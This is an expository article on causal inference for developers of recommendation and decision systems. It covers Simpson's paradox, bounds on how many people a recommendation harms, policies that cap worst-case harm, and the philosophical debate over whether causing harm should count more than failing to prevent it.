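Developers of a live recommender commonly test a new model "offline", by checking how well it predicts what past users liked, but those users mostly saw what the old model recommended. Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2021), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, found that a very small minority of frequently shown items acts as a confounder in such tests. When they grouped the data to allow for this, the resulting ranking of rival models agreed better with the ranking from randomised data than the standard test's ranking did, by 14% on one dataset and 40% on another.

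Bottou and colleagues published click counts from the search engine Bing in which the overall result reverses in both subgroups. They wanted to know whether people click more on the second ad on a page when the first is attractive, meaning that the system predicts a high chance of a click on it. Overall, the second ad got clicks on 149 of 2,000 pages (7.5%) with an attractive first ad and 124 of 2,000 (6.2%) with an unattractive one. The researchers then split the pages by the second ad's own predicted chance of a click. Where that chance was low, the second ad got 71 clicks on 1,500 pages (4.7%) below an attractive first ad and 92 on 1,823 (5.0%) below an unattractive one. Where it was high, the second ad got 78 clicks on 500 pages (15.6%) and 32 on 176 (18.2%). In both groups, the second ad did slightly worse below an attractive ad.

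The likely explanation is that people looking to buy something click more on every ad. But the differences are small, and Bottou and colleagues warn that other, unknown confounders could reverse the conclusion again. The kidney data have the same weakness. Bottou suggests the availability of an experienced surgeon, which nobody recorded, might have affected both the choice of operation and its success.

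Choosing treatments at random solves this in principle, because no trait of the patient or user can then influence the choice. But a small or unlucky experiment can still mislead. *Beyond Basic A/B testing* (2025) describes a randomised test of a new algorithm for recommending ads in a feed. At first, the new and old algorithms seemed to lead to similar numbers of conversions, meaning sales or other responses that the advertiser wants. However, users from a segment that rarely converts were over-represented in the group that got the new algorithm. Within segments, the new algorithm did better. The totals hid this gain without completely reversing it, but a company that looked only at the totals might have rejected the better system.

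### A mistake or a conflict of interests

People find Simpson's paradox shocking because they feel sure that a drug that is bad for men and bad for women can't be good for people. In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage turned a similar intuition into a rule for decisions, which he called the *sure-thing principle*. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Republicans would, so he should buy it without waiting for the result.

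The philosopher Richard Jeffrey found an exception. Suppose the election is for mayor, the businessman thinks the Democrat would be a disaster for the city, and buying the property would help the Democrat win. He would be glad to buy after the election, whoever had won, but might sensibly refuse to buy before it. In *The Sure-Thing Principle*, Pearl therefore adds a condition. An action that raises the chance of a good outcome in every subgroup must also raise it in the whole population, provided the action does not change the relative sizes of the subgroups.

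The proof is short. If a share p of people are in group 1 whichever option they get, then

overall effect = p × (effect in group 1) + (1 − p) × (effect in group 2)

and two negative effects cannot add up to a positive one. An operation doesn't change how many patients arrived with large stones, so the condition holds for the kidney data, and B cannot really be worse for both groups and better overall. The blood-pressure drug breaks the condition because it moves patients from one group to the other.

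Better diagnosis can also violate the condition. When doctors start detecting milder cases of a disease, those patients move from the healthy group to the ill group. They were the least healthy people in the first group and are the healthiest in the second, so average survival rises in both even though nobody lives longer. Similarly, a health app that gets better at detecting heart conditions could report improved results both for users who have one and for users who don't, even if it hasn't helped anyone.

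Pearl's principle also gives developers a way to tell a misreading of the evidence from a real conflict of interests. If an option seems good on average but bad for every group, and it can't have changed who belongs to which group, somebody has misread the evidence. Correcting the mistake doesn't require one group to give anything up. If the figures are right, patients with small stones and patients with large ones both have better odds with A than with B. Success rates don't show how each patient would fare, but they don't imply that anyone must do worse with A.

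Vaccinating every child with Dengvaxia, by contrast, helped those who had already had dengue and harmed the rest, and reanalyzing the data could not change that. Such differences in effect do not by themselves produce a Simpson reversal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the trait that divides the groups must also be correlated with who gets the treatment, and the association must reverse in every group.

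Researchers sometimes confuse Simpson's paradox with a real difference in effects between subgroups. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training language models to be fairer in one respect makes them less fair in others. The pooled results showed no such side effect, but when the researchers separated them by context, they found that fairness with regard to physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability had become significantly worse in ambiguous situations. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but it looks more like a real difference in effects that the average concealed. If so, better statistics can reveal the loss but not remove it, and the developer has to either change the training or justify the loss to the people who bear it.

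## Can the number of people harmed be measured and capped?

A developer who has found a real average benefit will still want to know how many people the recommendation harms. Even a flawless trial can usually give only a range for this number, but good records can narrow the range enough to make it useful. The developer can then choose a policy that keeps the top of the range below a set cap.

### What a perfect trial leaves open

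Suppose an outcome is either good (1) or bad (0), such as whether a patient recovers. Everyone then belongs to one of four types.

| | Good outcome with the advice | Bad outcome with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome without it | Well either way | Harmed |
| Bad outcome without it | Helped | Unwell either way |

The people who do well without the advice are those who are well either way plus those it harms. The people who do well with it are those who are well either way plus those it helps. A trial measures these two totals, and the difference between them is

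ATE = share helped − share harmed

The trial therefore shows how many more people are helped than harmed, but not how many are helped or how many are harmed. If we move one person in a hundred from "well either way" to "harmed", and another from "unwell either way" to "helped", both success rates stay the same. More data would not reveal the change, because success rates don't show how the same person would fare under each option.

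The range still has limits, because no share can be negative. The share helped equals the ATE plus the share harmed, so an ATE of −10 percentage points means that the advice harms at least 10% of people. At the other end, everyone it harms would have done well without it and does badly with it, so the harmed can't outnumber either of those groups. Together these give

max(0, −ATE) ≤ harm rate ≤ min(P(Y(0) = 1), P(Y(1) = 0))

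Kallus proves that the success rates alone cannot give tighter limits. In the website test described earlier, the ATE is zero and 50% of users engage under each design, so the limits are 0 and 50%.

The Swiss refugee trial leaves a similar gap. Among the later arrivals, between 0 and 34.4% of cases would have found work under ordinary placement but found none where the algorithm sent them. The upper limit is the share that found no work under the algorithm. The employment rates alone don't rule it out, but it is hard to believe, since it would mean that every case that would have gone without work under ordinary placement found work under the algorithm.

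### Narrowing the range

The same limits apply within any group of people who share recorded characteristics, and averaging them over all the groups gives a range that is at least as narrow:

average of max(0, −CATE(X)) ≤ harm rate ≤ average of min(P(Y(0) = 1 | X), P(Y(1) = 0 | X))

Suppose half the users in the website test are regulars, 90% of whom engage whichever design they see, and half are occasional visitors, 10% of whom do. Only 10% of the regulars fail to engage with the new design, so it can harm at most 10% of them. Only 10% of the occasional visitors engage with the old design, so the new one can harm at most 10% of them too. The possible share of all users harmed therefore narrows from 0–50% to 0–10%.

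Now suppose instead that engagement rises from 10% to 90% among the younger half of users and falls from 90% to 10% among the older half. The new design must harm between 80% and 90% of the older users and at most 10% of the younger ones, or between 40% and 50% of all users. The overall engagement rates are the same as before, but this time we can tell from the records that the change harms many people.

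The range of possible harm rates narrows as the records predict outcomes better. In a simulation by Kallus, it shrank from 0–50% to exactly 25% as the predictions improved. But the harm rate is known exactly only if, for practically every kind of person, the records predict the result of at least one of the two options with certainty, and few real records do that.

Kallus also used data from a French experiment that randomly assigned unemployed people to standard services, intensive counselling by a public agency, or similar counselling by private firms. If the public programme replaced the private one, the share of people who find work within six months would rise by an estimated 1.22 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.35 to 2.8 (Kallus, 2023, *Treatment Effect Risk*). That is a relative increase of 4.9%, which implies that about 25% found work under the private programme.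 Without personal details, the harm rate could therefore be anything from zero to about 25%. Details such as age, education and work history predicted the outcomes rather poorly, but they raised the lower limit above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so some people must lose from the change although the average doesn't show it.

The estimation method guards against chance differences between subgroups by using one part of the data to find the groups that seem to lose and another to measure how much they lose. In a randomised experiment, a model that picks the wrong groups makes the lower limit too low rather than too high. A lower limit clearly above zero is therefore good evidence of harm, even if the model is crude. It doesn't show which individuals the change harmed, though a developer could start by looking at the groups with a negative CATE.

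### How much the worst-affected lose

The harm rate counts someone who loses an hour's sleep the same as someone who has a heart attack. *Treatment Effect Risk* therefore uses a measure from finance, *conditional value at risk*, which here means the average individual treatment effect among, say, the worst-affected tenth of people. In the exercise example, these are the 100 people with heart conditions, and their average effect is −10.

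A trial can't directly measure the average effect on the worst-affected tenth either. Kallus imagines an outcome with the same bell-shaped distribution under both options, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If switching options affects nobody, the average effect on the worst-affected tenth is 0. If it reverses everyone's position, so that a person who would have scored +1 scores −1, the worst-affected tenth lose an average of 3.5. Comparing the lowest-scoring tenth under each option would show no difference in either case, even though the people at the bottom under one option may be at the top under the other.

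A developer can use records to show that the worst-affected people lose at least a certain amount on average. The developer ranks people by their CATE and takes the average for the lowest tenth. The tenth who are actually worst affected must fare at least this badly on average, because no other tenth can fare worse. If the exercise assistant records only whether someone is over sixty, the CATE for the 200 over-sixties is −4. The developer can conclude that the worst-affected tenth lose at least 4 units each on average, although they actually lose 10.

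Showing that the worst-affected tenth lose no more than a certain amount is harder, because the limit depends on how far individuals can differ from their group's average. If nobody's effect is more than 6 units below their CATE, the average for the worst-affected tenth can't be lower than −4 − 6 = −10, which happens to be the true average here. The measured spread of outcomes under each option also gives a limit, but often a loose one. In the bell-curve example, it guarantees only that the worst-affected tenth lose no more than 6 each on average.

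A developer can't just average the lowest tenth of a model's predictions, because many of them will be too low by mistake. The same problem in reverse inflated the forecasts for refugee placement. After correcting for this, Kallus finds that the small average gain from the French change comes with a loss for a substantial part of the population.

### Getting the most benefit under a cap

In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) accept that almost any policy for a large population will harm someone. They look for the policy change that raises the average outcome most while keeping worst-case harm, the top of the range, below a cap. They start from a much-debated example in which a treatment raises survival by 28 percentage points among both women and men. Among women it saves 28% and harms nobody, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21%.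 Whether to withhold it from men is a hard question, but they think it uncontroversial that women should get it first if there isn't enough for everyone.

Mathematically, this is a *knapsack problem*. A hiker who can carry only so much weight should pack the items with the most value per kilogram first. Here each item is a group of people, its value is the average gain from changing their treatment, and its weight is the worst-case harm:

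maximise E(gain(X) × c(X)) subject to E(worst-case harm(X) × c(X)) ≤ B

where B is the cap and c(X) is the share of group X whose treatment changes. The solution is to give each group a priority score, its CATE gain divided by its worst-case harm, and to start with the highest. If the cap leaves room for only part of the last group, a lottery decides who changes.

Their example has three treatments and two kinds of patient, A and B, which makes six groups of equal size. Two groups already receive the best treatment for them. The other four are as follows.

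| Group | Success rate now | Success rate on the best treatment | Gain | Worst-case harm | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on treatment 0 | 15% | 65% | 0.50 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| A, on treatment 2 | 20% | 65% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.25 |
| B, on treatment 0 | 55% | 95% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 8.0 |
| B, on treatment 1 | 65% | 95% | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 |

Group A has the largest gain, 0.50, but scores 3.3, while group B has a gain of 0.40 and scores 8.0. In group B, 5% of patients do badly on the group's best treatment, so switching to it can't harm more than 5% of them. In group A, 35% do badly on the group's best treatment, so the switch could harm all of the 15% who were doing well before.

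Suppose each group has 100 people and the cap allows at most 15 people to be harmed. A developer who starts with the largest average gain uses the whole cap on the first group in the table and gets 50 extra successes. A developer who follows the priority scores first changes the treatment of both B groups, which adds 70 successes and harms at most 10 people. The cap then leaves room to change the treatment of a third of the first group, which adds about 17 successes and harms at most 5 people, for a total of about 87 extra successes.

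Each time the cap is raised, the policy gains fewer successes per possible harm. Allowing the first 5 possible harms adds 40 successes, or 8 for each, while allowing the last 20 adds 45, or 2.25 for each. The score of the last group to change treatment is therefore the rate at which the policy trades average benefit against possible harm.

These scores assume the worst about how each person's outcomes under the two treatments are related. Under the milder assumption that patients who do well on one treatment are no less likely than others to do well on the other, worst-case harm in the first group falls from 0.15 to 0.15 × 0.35, or about 0.05, and the group moves from third place to second. This assumption affects who gets the better treatment first, but a trial can't test it.

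When outcomes are simply good or bad, Scauda and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that moves people only to the best treatment for their group. This can fail when outcomes come in degrees. In one example, the current treatment gives 70% of patients a score of 0 and 30% a score of 2. A steady alternative gives everyone 1, and a risky one gives 40% a score of 0 and 60% a score of 2. The risky treatment has the best average score, 1.2, but its worst-case loss is an average of 0.6 per person, compared with 0.3 for the steady one. Under a cap of 0.3, everyone could have the steady treatment, for an average score of 1. Only half could have the risky one, with the rest staying on the current treatment, for an average of 0.9.

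Scauda and colleagues also applied their scores to I-SPY2, an ongoing trial of many breast cancer drugs given before surgery. They asked which pairings of treatment and tumour subtype doctors might consider dropping first. They used the records of 987 patients, covering ten treatments and four subtypes, and counted a complete response, meaning no invasive cancer remained at surgery, as a good outcome.

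Ranking by average gain put only one pairing in the top tier, the control treatment for triple-negative tumours, which lack the three receptors doctors usually test for. Ranking by the worst-case score put three pairings there, all involving the control treatment. The raw response rates suggest why the worst-case score narrowed the gap between pairings. The response rate for triple-negative tumours was 19% on the control treatment and 66% on the best drug, compared with 16% and 51% for tumours with both hormone receptors and the HER2 protein. The possible gain is larger for triple-negative patients, 47 points compared with 36, but so is the worst-case harm, 19 points compared with 16, and the resulting scores are close, at 2.5 and 2.3.

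The tiers are very uncertain. One pairing ranked above another if it was more than 70% likely to have the higher score, which is a loose standard. In simulations with the trial's sample sizes, only about half of the true top three pairings appeared in the estimated top three. The chance of getting each drug also depended on finer details of the tumour and on earlier results, so it may not be fair to compare the raw rates. Scauda and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration and warn against using it as clinical advice.

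### A cap that holds when predictions are poor

The priority scores depend on estimated success rates, so a policy based on bad estimates can exceed its cap without anyone noticing. Jin and Egami (2026), in *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, propose a method that keeps to the cap even if the prediction model is useless. For a chosen cap α, it guarantees that

P(Y(π(X)) < Y(0)) ≤ α

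for the next person who comes along. Among 1,000 new people and with a cap of 2.5%, the policy will therefore harm no more than 25 on average.

The developer splits the records of a randomised trial into two parts. One part trains a model that gives each person a priority score, which is again the expected gain divided by the worst-case harm. In the other part, the developer flags every participant whom the treatment might harm, meaning anyone who had it and did badly or who went without it and did well. For a new person, the developer then calculates

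p = (1 + number of flagged participants who score at least as high) / (1 + number of participants)

and gives the treatment only if p is no greater than α. With 999 participants and a cap of 2.5%, the new person gets the treatment only if no more than 24 flagged participants score as high or higher.

To see why this works, suppose we add the new person to the 999 participants and rank everyone in that thousand whom the treatment would harm, from highest score to lowest. All of the harmed participants are flagged, so a harmed newcomer can get the treatment only by ranking among the first 25. The newcomer is equally likely to be any of the 1,000 people, so the chance of this is at most 25 in 1,000. The cap holds however good or bad the scores are, but a bad model ranks people poorly, so fewer of them benefit.

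Many flagged people are not harmed, which makes the method cautious. To limit these errors, Jin and Egami use whichever half of the trial wrongly flags fewer people of each kind. For instance, if one kind of person nearly always does well with the treatment, the method checks them against participants who received it, since few of those are flagged.

The guarantee assumes that new users come from the same population as the trial's participants, that researchers assigned the treatment at random with known probabilities, and that each outcome is either good or bad. Without a randomised trial, the guarantee holds only approximately and in large samples. The records must then include every trait that influenced both treatment and outcome, and the developer must have a correct model of either who got the treatment or how people fared. The cap also applies only to the population as a whole, so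 a harm rate of 2.5% could mean 25% in one tenth of the population and none elsewhere. To cap harm within each group, the developer can run the procedure separately for each one, as Jin and Egami suggest for cases where fairness matters.

Jin and Egami tested the method on an experiment in which people described a conspiracy theory they believed and then talked to a GPT model. The model tried to talk some of them out of the belief and had a neutral conversation with the others. They counted an outcome as good if the person's belief in the theory was below 50 after the conversation, and set a cap of 2.5%. The results for the 667 people in their test set were as follows.

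| Who gets the persuasive chat | Number of people | Estimated worst-case harm rate | Share with a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 667 | 3.9% | 27.4% |
| People the method selects | 605 | 2.5% | 25.4% |
| A random 2.5% | 16 | 0.1% | 10.4% |
| Nobody | 0 | 0% | 10.0% |

A person counts as harmed if they would have ended up below 50 after a neutral chat but not after the persuasive one. Based on the overall success rates alone, the harm rate could be as high as 10%. Taking participants' characteristics into account lowers that upper limit to 3.9%. Keeping to the cap reduces the average gain by about a ninth, because 62 people don't get the persuasive chat. The standard errors on the two main harm figures are about one percentage point, so giving everyone the persuasive chat might also have met the cap.

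Jin and Egami's simulations are a harder test because they pair the two outcomes in the most harmful way possible. Their method stayed within a 10% cap, while three alternatives far exceeded it. One of these was designed to limit harm but assumed that a person's two outcomes are not negatively correlated, which was false in these simulations.

### Penalties for repeated decisions

A health system may have to choose a treatment for the same person many times. The method in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* handles such cases with a penalty instead of a cap:

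adjusted outcome = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate compares each treatment with a reference treatment, and a higher penalty on harm, β, makes the policy more cautious. For a one-off decision between two options, the policy recommends the new treatment when its gain divided by its harm rate exceeds β, so each penalty corresponds to some cap on harm.

In the paper's introductory example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages has the highest total score, 30, but half of the operations leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery followed by medication scores 29 and lowers the harm rate to a quarter.

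The method doesn't use the worst case. It assumes a particular correlation, ρ, between a person's two outcomes, and this turns the range into a single number. For bell-shaped outcomes,

harm rate = Φ(−gain / s), where s² = σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρσ₁σ₀

Here σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations of the two outcomes, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If a treatment raises the mean by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the harm rate is 31% when ρ is −1, 24% when ρ is 0, 16% when ρ is 0.5 and zero when ρ is 1. The data can't show which value of ρ is right, so the paper recommends trying several. The method also assumes that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the result.

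The paper tests the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each with 60 monthly measurements. A policy trained only to raise the average outcome reached an outcome score of 6.06 with a harm rate of 27%. The lightest penalty roughly halved the harm rate, to 12–13%, and lowered the outcome score by 6–12%. The heaviest penalty reduced the harm rate to 7–8% and the outcome score by 16–19%. All of these policies did better on both measures than the treatments in the original records, which had an outcome score of 3.35 and a harm rate of 38%.

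The paper calls the penalised outcomes comparable to the unpenalised ones, which seems generous for a loss of up to 19%. It also tests correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1 but no negative ones, which would have implied more harm. It reports the same harm rate for the average-only policy, 0.268, at all three correlations, although the formula implies that it should vary. The size of the reduction is therefore in doubt.

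The method's guarantee is weaker than a cap. With enough data, the learned policy's harm rate approaches that of the best policy for the chosen penalty β. But the developer picks β without knowing what harm rate will result, and may have to try several values to reach an acceptable rate.

### A cap of zero

A cap of zero on worst-case harm, which the medical maxim "first, do no harm" might suggest, allows a recommendation only if nobody in the group would do well without it or everybody would do well with it. Suppose a drug raises survival from 1% to 99%. The 1% who die with the drug might be the same people who would have survived without it, so a zero cap forbids the drug, and 98 more people in every hundred die.

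A zero cap would also have ruled out Dengvaxia for children who had already had dengue. The vaccine lowers their risk of hospitalisation by about 80%, but some vaccinated children are still hospitalised, and nobody can show that they would have been without the vaccine. In conformal policy learning, p is never zero because the formula adds 1 to the count of flagged participants, so nobody gets the treatment under a zero cap, whatever the trial found.

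A zero cap also doesn't protect people from a bad baseline. Suppose doctors already use a drug that lowers the recovery rate from 50% to 40%. In the worst case, withdrawing it would harm all 40% who recover on it, so a zero cap would keep the drug in use.

A developer could instead forbid only harm that the data can prove, by requiring the lower limit of the range to be zero. This would add no restriction to the CATE rule, which a developer who cared only about the average would follow. A group's lower limit is above zero only when its CATE is negative, and the rule already withholds the advice from such groups.

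A cap has to be above zero to change some recommendations without blocking nearly all of them. Choosing the number depends partly on whether causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one. A developer who thinks it is no worse doesn't need a cap, because the average already subtracts each harm once. In the example with A and B patients, a developer who subtracted every possible harm two more times would still change the treatment of all four groups, because the lowest score is 2.25. Up to 45 of the 600 people could then be worse off.

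## Should causing a harm count for more than failing to prevent one?

Many people think it is worse to push a stranger into a river than to fail to pull one out. Philosophers call this the distinction between *doing* and *allowing* harm. Doctors have a version of it in "first, do no harm", which puts their duty not to harm patients before their duty to help them. An average does not reflect this distinction, because a death a drug causes and a death it fails to prevent lower the survival rate by the same amount. A developer who thinks causing a harm is worse than failing to prevent one therefore has to change what the system maximises.

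### A penalty on harm

Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2, the drug mentioned earlier, cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients recover. But treatment 1 kills no one, while 10% of the people who take treatment 2 die from it when they would have recovered untreated.

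Compared with no treatment, the average gain splits into expected benefit minus expected harm:

Treatment 1: 0.3 = 0.3 − 0

Treatment 2: 0.3 = 0.4 − 0.1

Doctors, according to the paper, systematically favour treatment 1, but a developer who looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer it. Richens and colleagues therefore propose a *harm-penalised utility*:

V = U − λh

Here U measures how well the patient fares, h is the harm compared with the baseline, and λ is the developer's aversion to harm. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, treatment 1 scores 0.8 on average and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 1 scores higher whenever λ is above zero. Since U already subtracts each harm once, the penalty makes a unit of harm count 1 + λ times as much as a unit of benefit. With a λ of 1, treatment 2 scores 0.7. The developer would prefer a harmless treatment with a survival rate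 of 71% to treatment 2, accepting nine more deaths per hundred patients to avoid causing any.

Aversion to harm differs from aversion to risk. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages an investment for Alice, who expects a return of $100 with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return Alice's $80. If the assistant maximises expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20, so Alice loses $2,000 if she would otherwise have lost $100. If it penalises variance, it never makes the $10 trade, and with a large enough penalty it cancels the investment. Variance includes ordinary market swings that the assistant did not cause. If it penalises harm instead, it makes the $10 trade once λ is high enough, about 12 on these figures.

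A penalty on harm can greatly reduce harm with little loss of average benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their penalty to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using results from randomised trials. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Near the best dose, small improvements in the average effect came with large increases in harm, so a lower dose could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the average effect. The harm figures depend on the model's assumption about how one patient would respond to different doses, which a trial can't fully check.

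Scoring a death after treatment 2 as worse than a death after treatment 1 is simpler than using the harm penalty, but it isn't always safe. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any fixed scoring of actions and outcomes can favor a needlessly harmful option if the treatments' effects change in certain ways. An option is needlessly harmful if another does at least as much good on average and causes less harm. Retraining the system with the same scoring would not help. The proof doesn't show that such a change is likely, though, and using the harm penalty requires knowing how people would have fared under the baseline.

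### What counts as causing a harm

The penalty matches the distinction between doing and allowing only if the baseline is to leave people alone. With that baseline, doing nothing never counts as a harm, however many people die. But for someone with a duty to help, like the doctor in the earlier example, the natural baseline is to help, so doing nothing can count as a harm.

People can also cause harm without leaving anyone worse off. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, yet Alice has surely harmed him. Richens and colleagues deal with this by counting only the direct effect of the theft and ignoring that it stopped Eve.

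That solution doesn't suit every case. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots Bob to spare him the pain. Some philosophers think Alice has not harmed Bob. Now suppose Alice steals $1 from Bob and so prevents Eve from stealing $2 from him. Most people would say Alice has harmed Bob, although the two cases have the same causal structure. A formula that uses only the causal structure must give the same answer in both cases, so someone has to decide which effects to count.

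### A drug that saves some men and kills others

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) gives the example of a drug that saves 28% of women and harms none, but saves 49% of men and kills 21%. In the paper's invented trial, the drug raises survival from 21% to 49% in both sexes. By the limits in the previous section, the trial alone shows only that between 0% and 21% of each sex would die with the drug but live without it.

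Mueller and Pearl then add a survey of people who were free to take the drug or avoid it. In each sex, 70% took it. Among men, 70% survived whether or not they took it. Among women, 27% of those who took it survived, compared with 70% of those who avoided it. The survey alone can't show the drug's effect, because the people who chose the drug may have been more ill, but it is informative when combined with the trial.

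Of every 100 men in the survey, 70 chose the drug, and 49 of those 70 survived. The trial shows that 49 would survive if all 100 took it. The men who chose the drug already account for all 49, so none of the 30 who avoided it would have survived on it. Yet 21 of those 30 survived without it, which means the drug would have killed them.

The trial also shows that 21 of the 100 men would survive if nobody took the drug. Those 21 are the men who avoided it and survived, so every man who took it would have died without it. The drug therefore saved the 49 who took it and survived.

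| Number of men out of 100 | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 49 who took it and survived | Live | Die |
| 21 who took it and died | Die | Die |
| 21 who avoided it and survived | Die | Live |
| 9 who avoided it and died | Die | Die |

The same reasoning shows that the drug harms no women. About 19 women in 100 take it and survive, but the trial shows that 49 would survive if all 100 took it. The other 30 must be the 30 women who avoided it, so all of them would have survived if they had taken it.

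This works only if the survey and the trial cover the same kind of people, which Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, think is implausible. They cite an arthritis study whose two parts followed nearly identical plans. The patients in the two parts differed at the start, and their results differed even when they took the same drug. If the surveyed men were healthier than the men in the trial, the estimate of harm would be too high. For example, if 60% of the trial's men would have survived under free choice, instead of the survey's 70%, the data would prove only that the drug kills at least 11%. Most surveys wouldn't give an exact figure anyway. With other invented survey results, Dawid and Senn find that the harm rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12%.

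Suppose, though, that the figure of 21% is right, and that a developer counts each man the drug kills w times as much as each man it saves. Giving the drug to 100 men is then worth 49 − 21w, which is negative if w is more than about 2.33. A developer who uses a weight of 3 will recommend the drug to women but not to men, and 28 more of every 100 men will die, since 21 survive without the drug and 49 survive with it.

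### The cost in lives

Dawid and Senn call this approach "dangerously misguided". The standard CATE rule already gives the most recoveries, so a rule that weights harm more heavily can change the recommendation only by letting more people die. They find it hard to see how that could be ethical.

People who believe that causing harm is worse than allowing it can reply that they never promised to minimise deaths, since they already think it can be wrong to kill one person to save several others. But that is a trade-off between people, and their distinction is harder to defend here. As long as nobody knows which men the drug would kill, each man has a 49% chance of survival with it and a 21% chance without it. Refusing him the drug lowers his chance of survival to protect him from one way of dying.

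Mueller and Pearl offer a different defence, that patients may care about harm even when survival rates are equal. They imagine a pain-relief drug for patients whose death rate is 10% with or without it. The drug might have no effect on survival, or it might save 10% of patients and kill another 10%. They expect that many people would take the drug in the first case but be afraid to take it in the second. They also expect that someone whose relative had recovered on it might feel safe enough to try it. However, a relative's recovery is evidence about a patient's own chance of survival, so Dawid and Senn could take it into account without giving harm extra weight.

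The harm rate is more useful as a sign of how much better doctors could do. If they could identify the 21% of men whom the drug would kill and give it only to the others, 70% of men would survive, compared with 49% if everyone were treated and 21% if no one were. In this example, doctors can identify those men by asking each man whether he wants the drug. Dawid and Senn point out that the men who want it would all die without it, while the men who don't want it would all die if they took it. A developer who followed each man's wishes would therefore achieve the 70% survival rate. Real patients are unlikely to choose so well, but their choices may still contain information that the trial didn't record.

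Like a cap of zero, a heavy weight on harm favours whatever doctors already do. A developer who gives harm a weight of 3 would refuse to introduce the drug. If it were already the standard treatment for men, the same developer would refuse to withdraw it, because withdrawal would kill 49 men in every 100 and save 21.

Sarvet and Stensrud trace the problem to the labels "action" and "inaction". Giving the drug to a man it would save and withholding it from a man it would kill each save one life. Withholding it can count for more only if giving the drug is an action and withholding it is not. If an AI system has to choose between two established drugs, there may be no good reason to call either choice inaction.

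### Judging harm by expected outcomes

Sarvet and Stensrud prefer to judge harm by what a doctor could have known, so they count only *interventionist harm*, which means choosing an option with a worse expected outcome. They argue that this fits medical ethics better than counterfactual harm does. In their well-known textbook, Beauchamp and Childress write that doctors must avoid imposing risks of harm as well as harm itself, and they judge doctors by a standard of due care. If two treatments do equally well on average, a doctor can meet that standard with either, even though some patients would have done better on the other.

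By this definition, recommending the drug to men is not harmful unless a particular man is known to have worse chances with it. Treatment 2 is not harmful either, because it has the same recovery rate as treatment 1 and a higher rate than no treatment. Anyone who shares the doctors' preference for treatment 1 will think the definition leaves something out.

Mueller and Pearl answered in a commentary that decision-makers need counterfactuals, because otherwise they would miss the danger to men. In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reply that the comparison was unfair, because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. When both analyses use it, the average effects also reveal the danger. The drug raises survival from 0 to 70% among men who would choose it, but causes interventionist harm among men who would avoid it, lowering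 their survival from 70% to 0.

They then show that, when researchers can properly combine a trial with a survey, the data prove counterfactual harm to someone exactly when they prove that the treatment lowers the average outcome among those who would choose it or those who would avoid it. The average effects also show which group to protect.

The proof is a good reason to doubt that developers need counterfactuals to detect harm in cases like this one. But it leaves open how much weight they should give the harm. If a system knows whether each man wants the drug, both sides will make the same recommendation. If it doesn't, the developer still has to choose whether to save 49 men and kill 21, or to do neither.

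### Russian roulette and bail

In *Russian roulette*, Gelman and Mikhaeil argue that giving harm extra weight can lead to absurd choices. A player has to choose one of two guns, spin its cylinder and fire it. Each gun holds a single bullet, but one has six chambers and the other has seven. The seven-chamber gun is obviously the better choice, since it gives the player a 6/7 (86%) chance of surviving instead of 5/6 (83%).

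Suppose we treat the six-chamber gun as the baseline and count a death caused by switching guns twice as much as a life saved by it. If the results of the two spins are independent, then

saved by switching = 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42

killed by switching = 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42

Doubling the weight on harm gives 6/42 − 10/42, which is negative, so the player should choose the gun that is more likely to kill. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) also treats the two outcomes as independent. If instead everyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the other gun, switching to the other gun would save 1 player in 42 and kill nobody.

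Gelman and Mikhaeil propose applying the extra weight for harm to probabilities instead of outcomes. Switching to the seven-chamber gun raises every player's chance of survival, so it harms no one. But *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) shows that the result depends on how the formula is written. One version compares the two guns' outcomes, and another multiplies them. The two versions always agree when each outcome is either life or death, but with probabilities, comparing favours the seven-chamber gun and multiplying favours the six-chamber one. Comparing gives the sensible answer, but only by choosing the better odds, so the extra weight on harm no longer makes a difference.

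The example is absurd partly because there is no moral reason to count deaths from one gun more than deaths from the other, since neither option leaves the player alone. Koch and colleagues apply the same numbers to a judge who must either release someone who has been arrested or set cash bail, which may mean detention until the trial. Suppose 83% of people would avoid rearrest if released and 86% would avoid it on bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%. They argue that a judge might reasonably care more about the harm the state does by coercing people than about the crime that coercion prevents, and so choose release.

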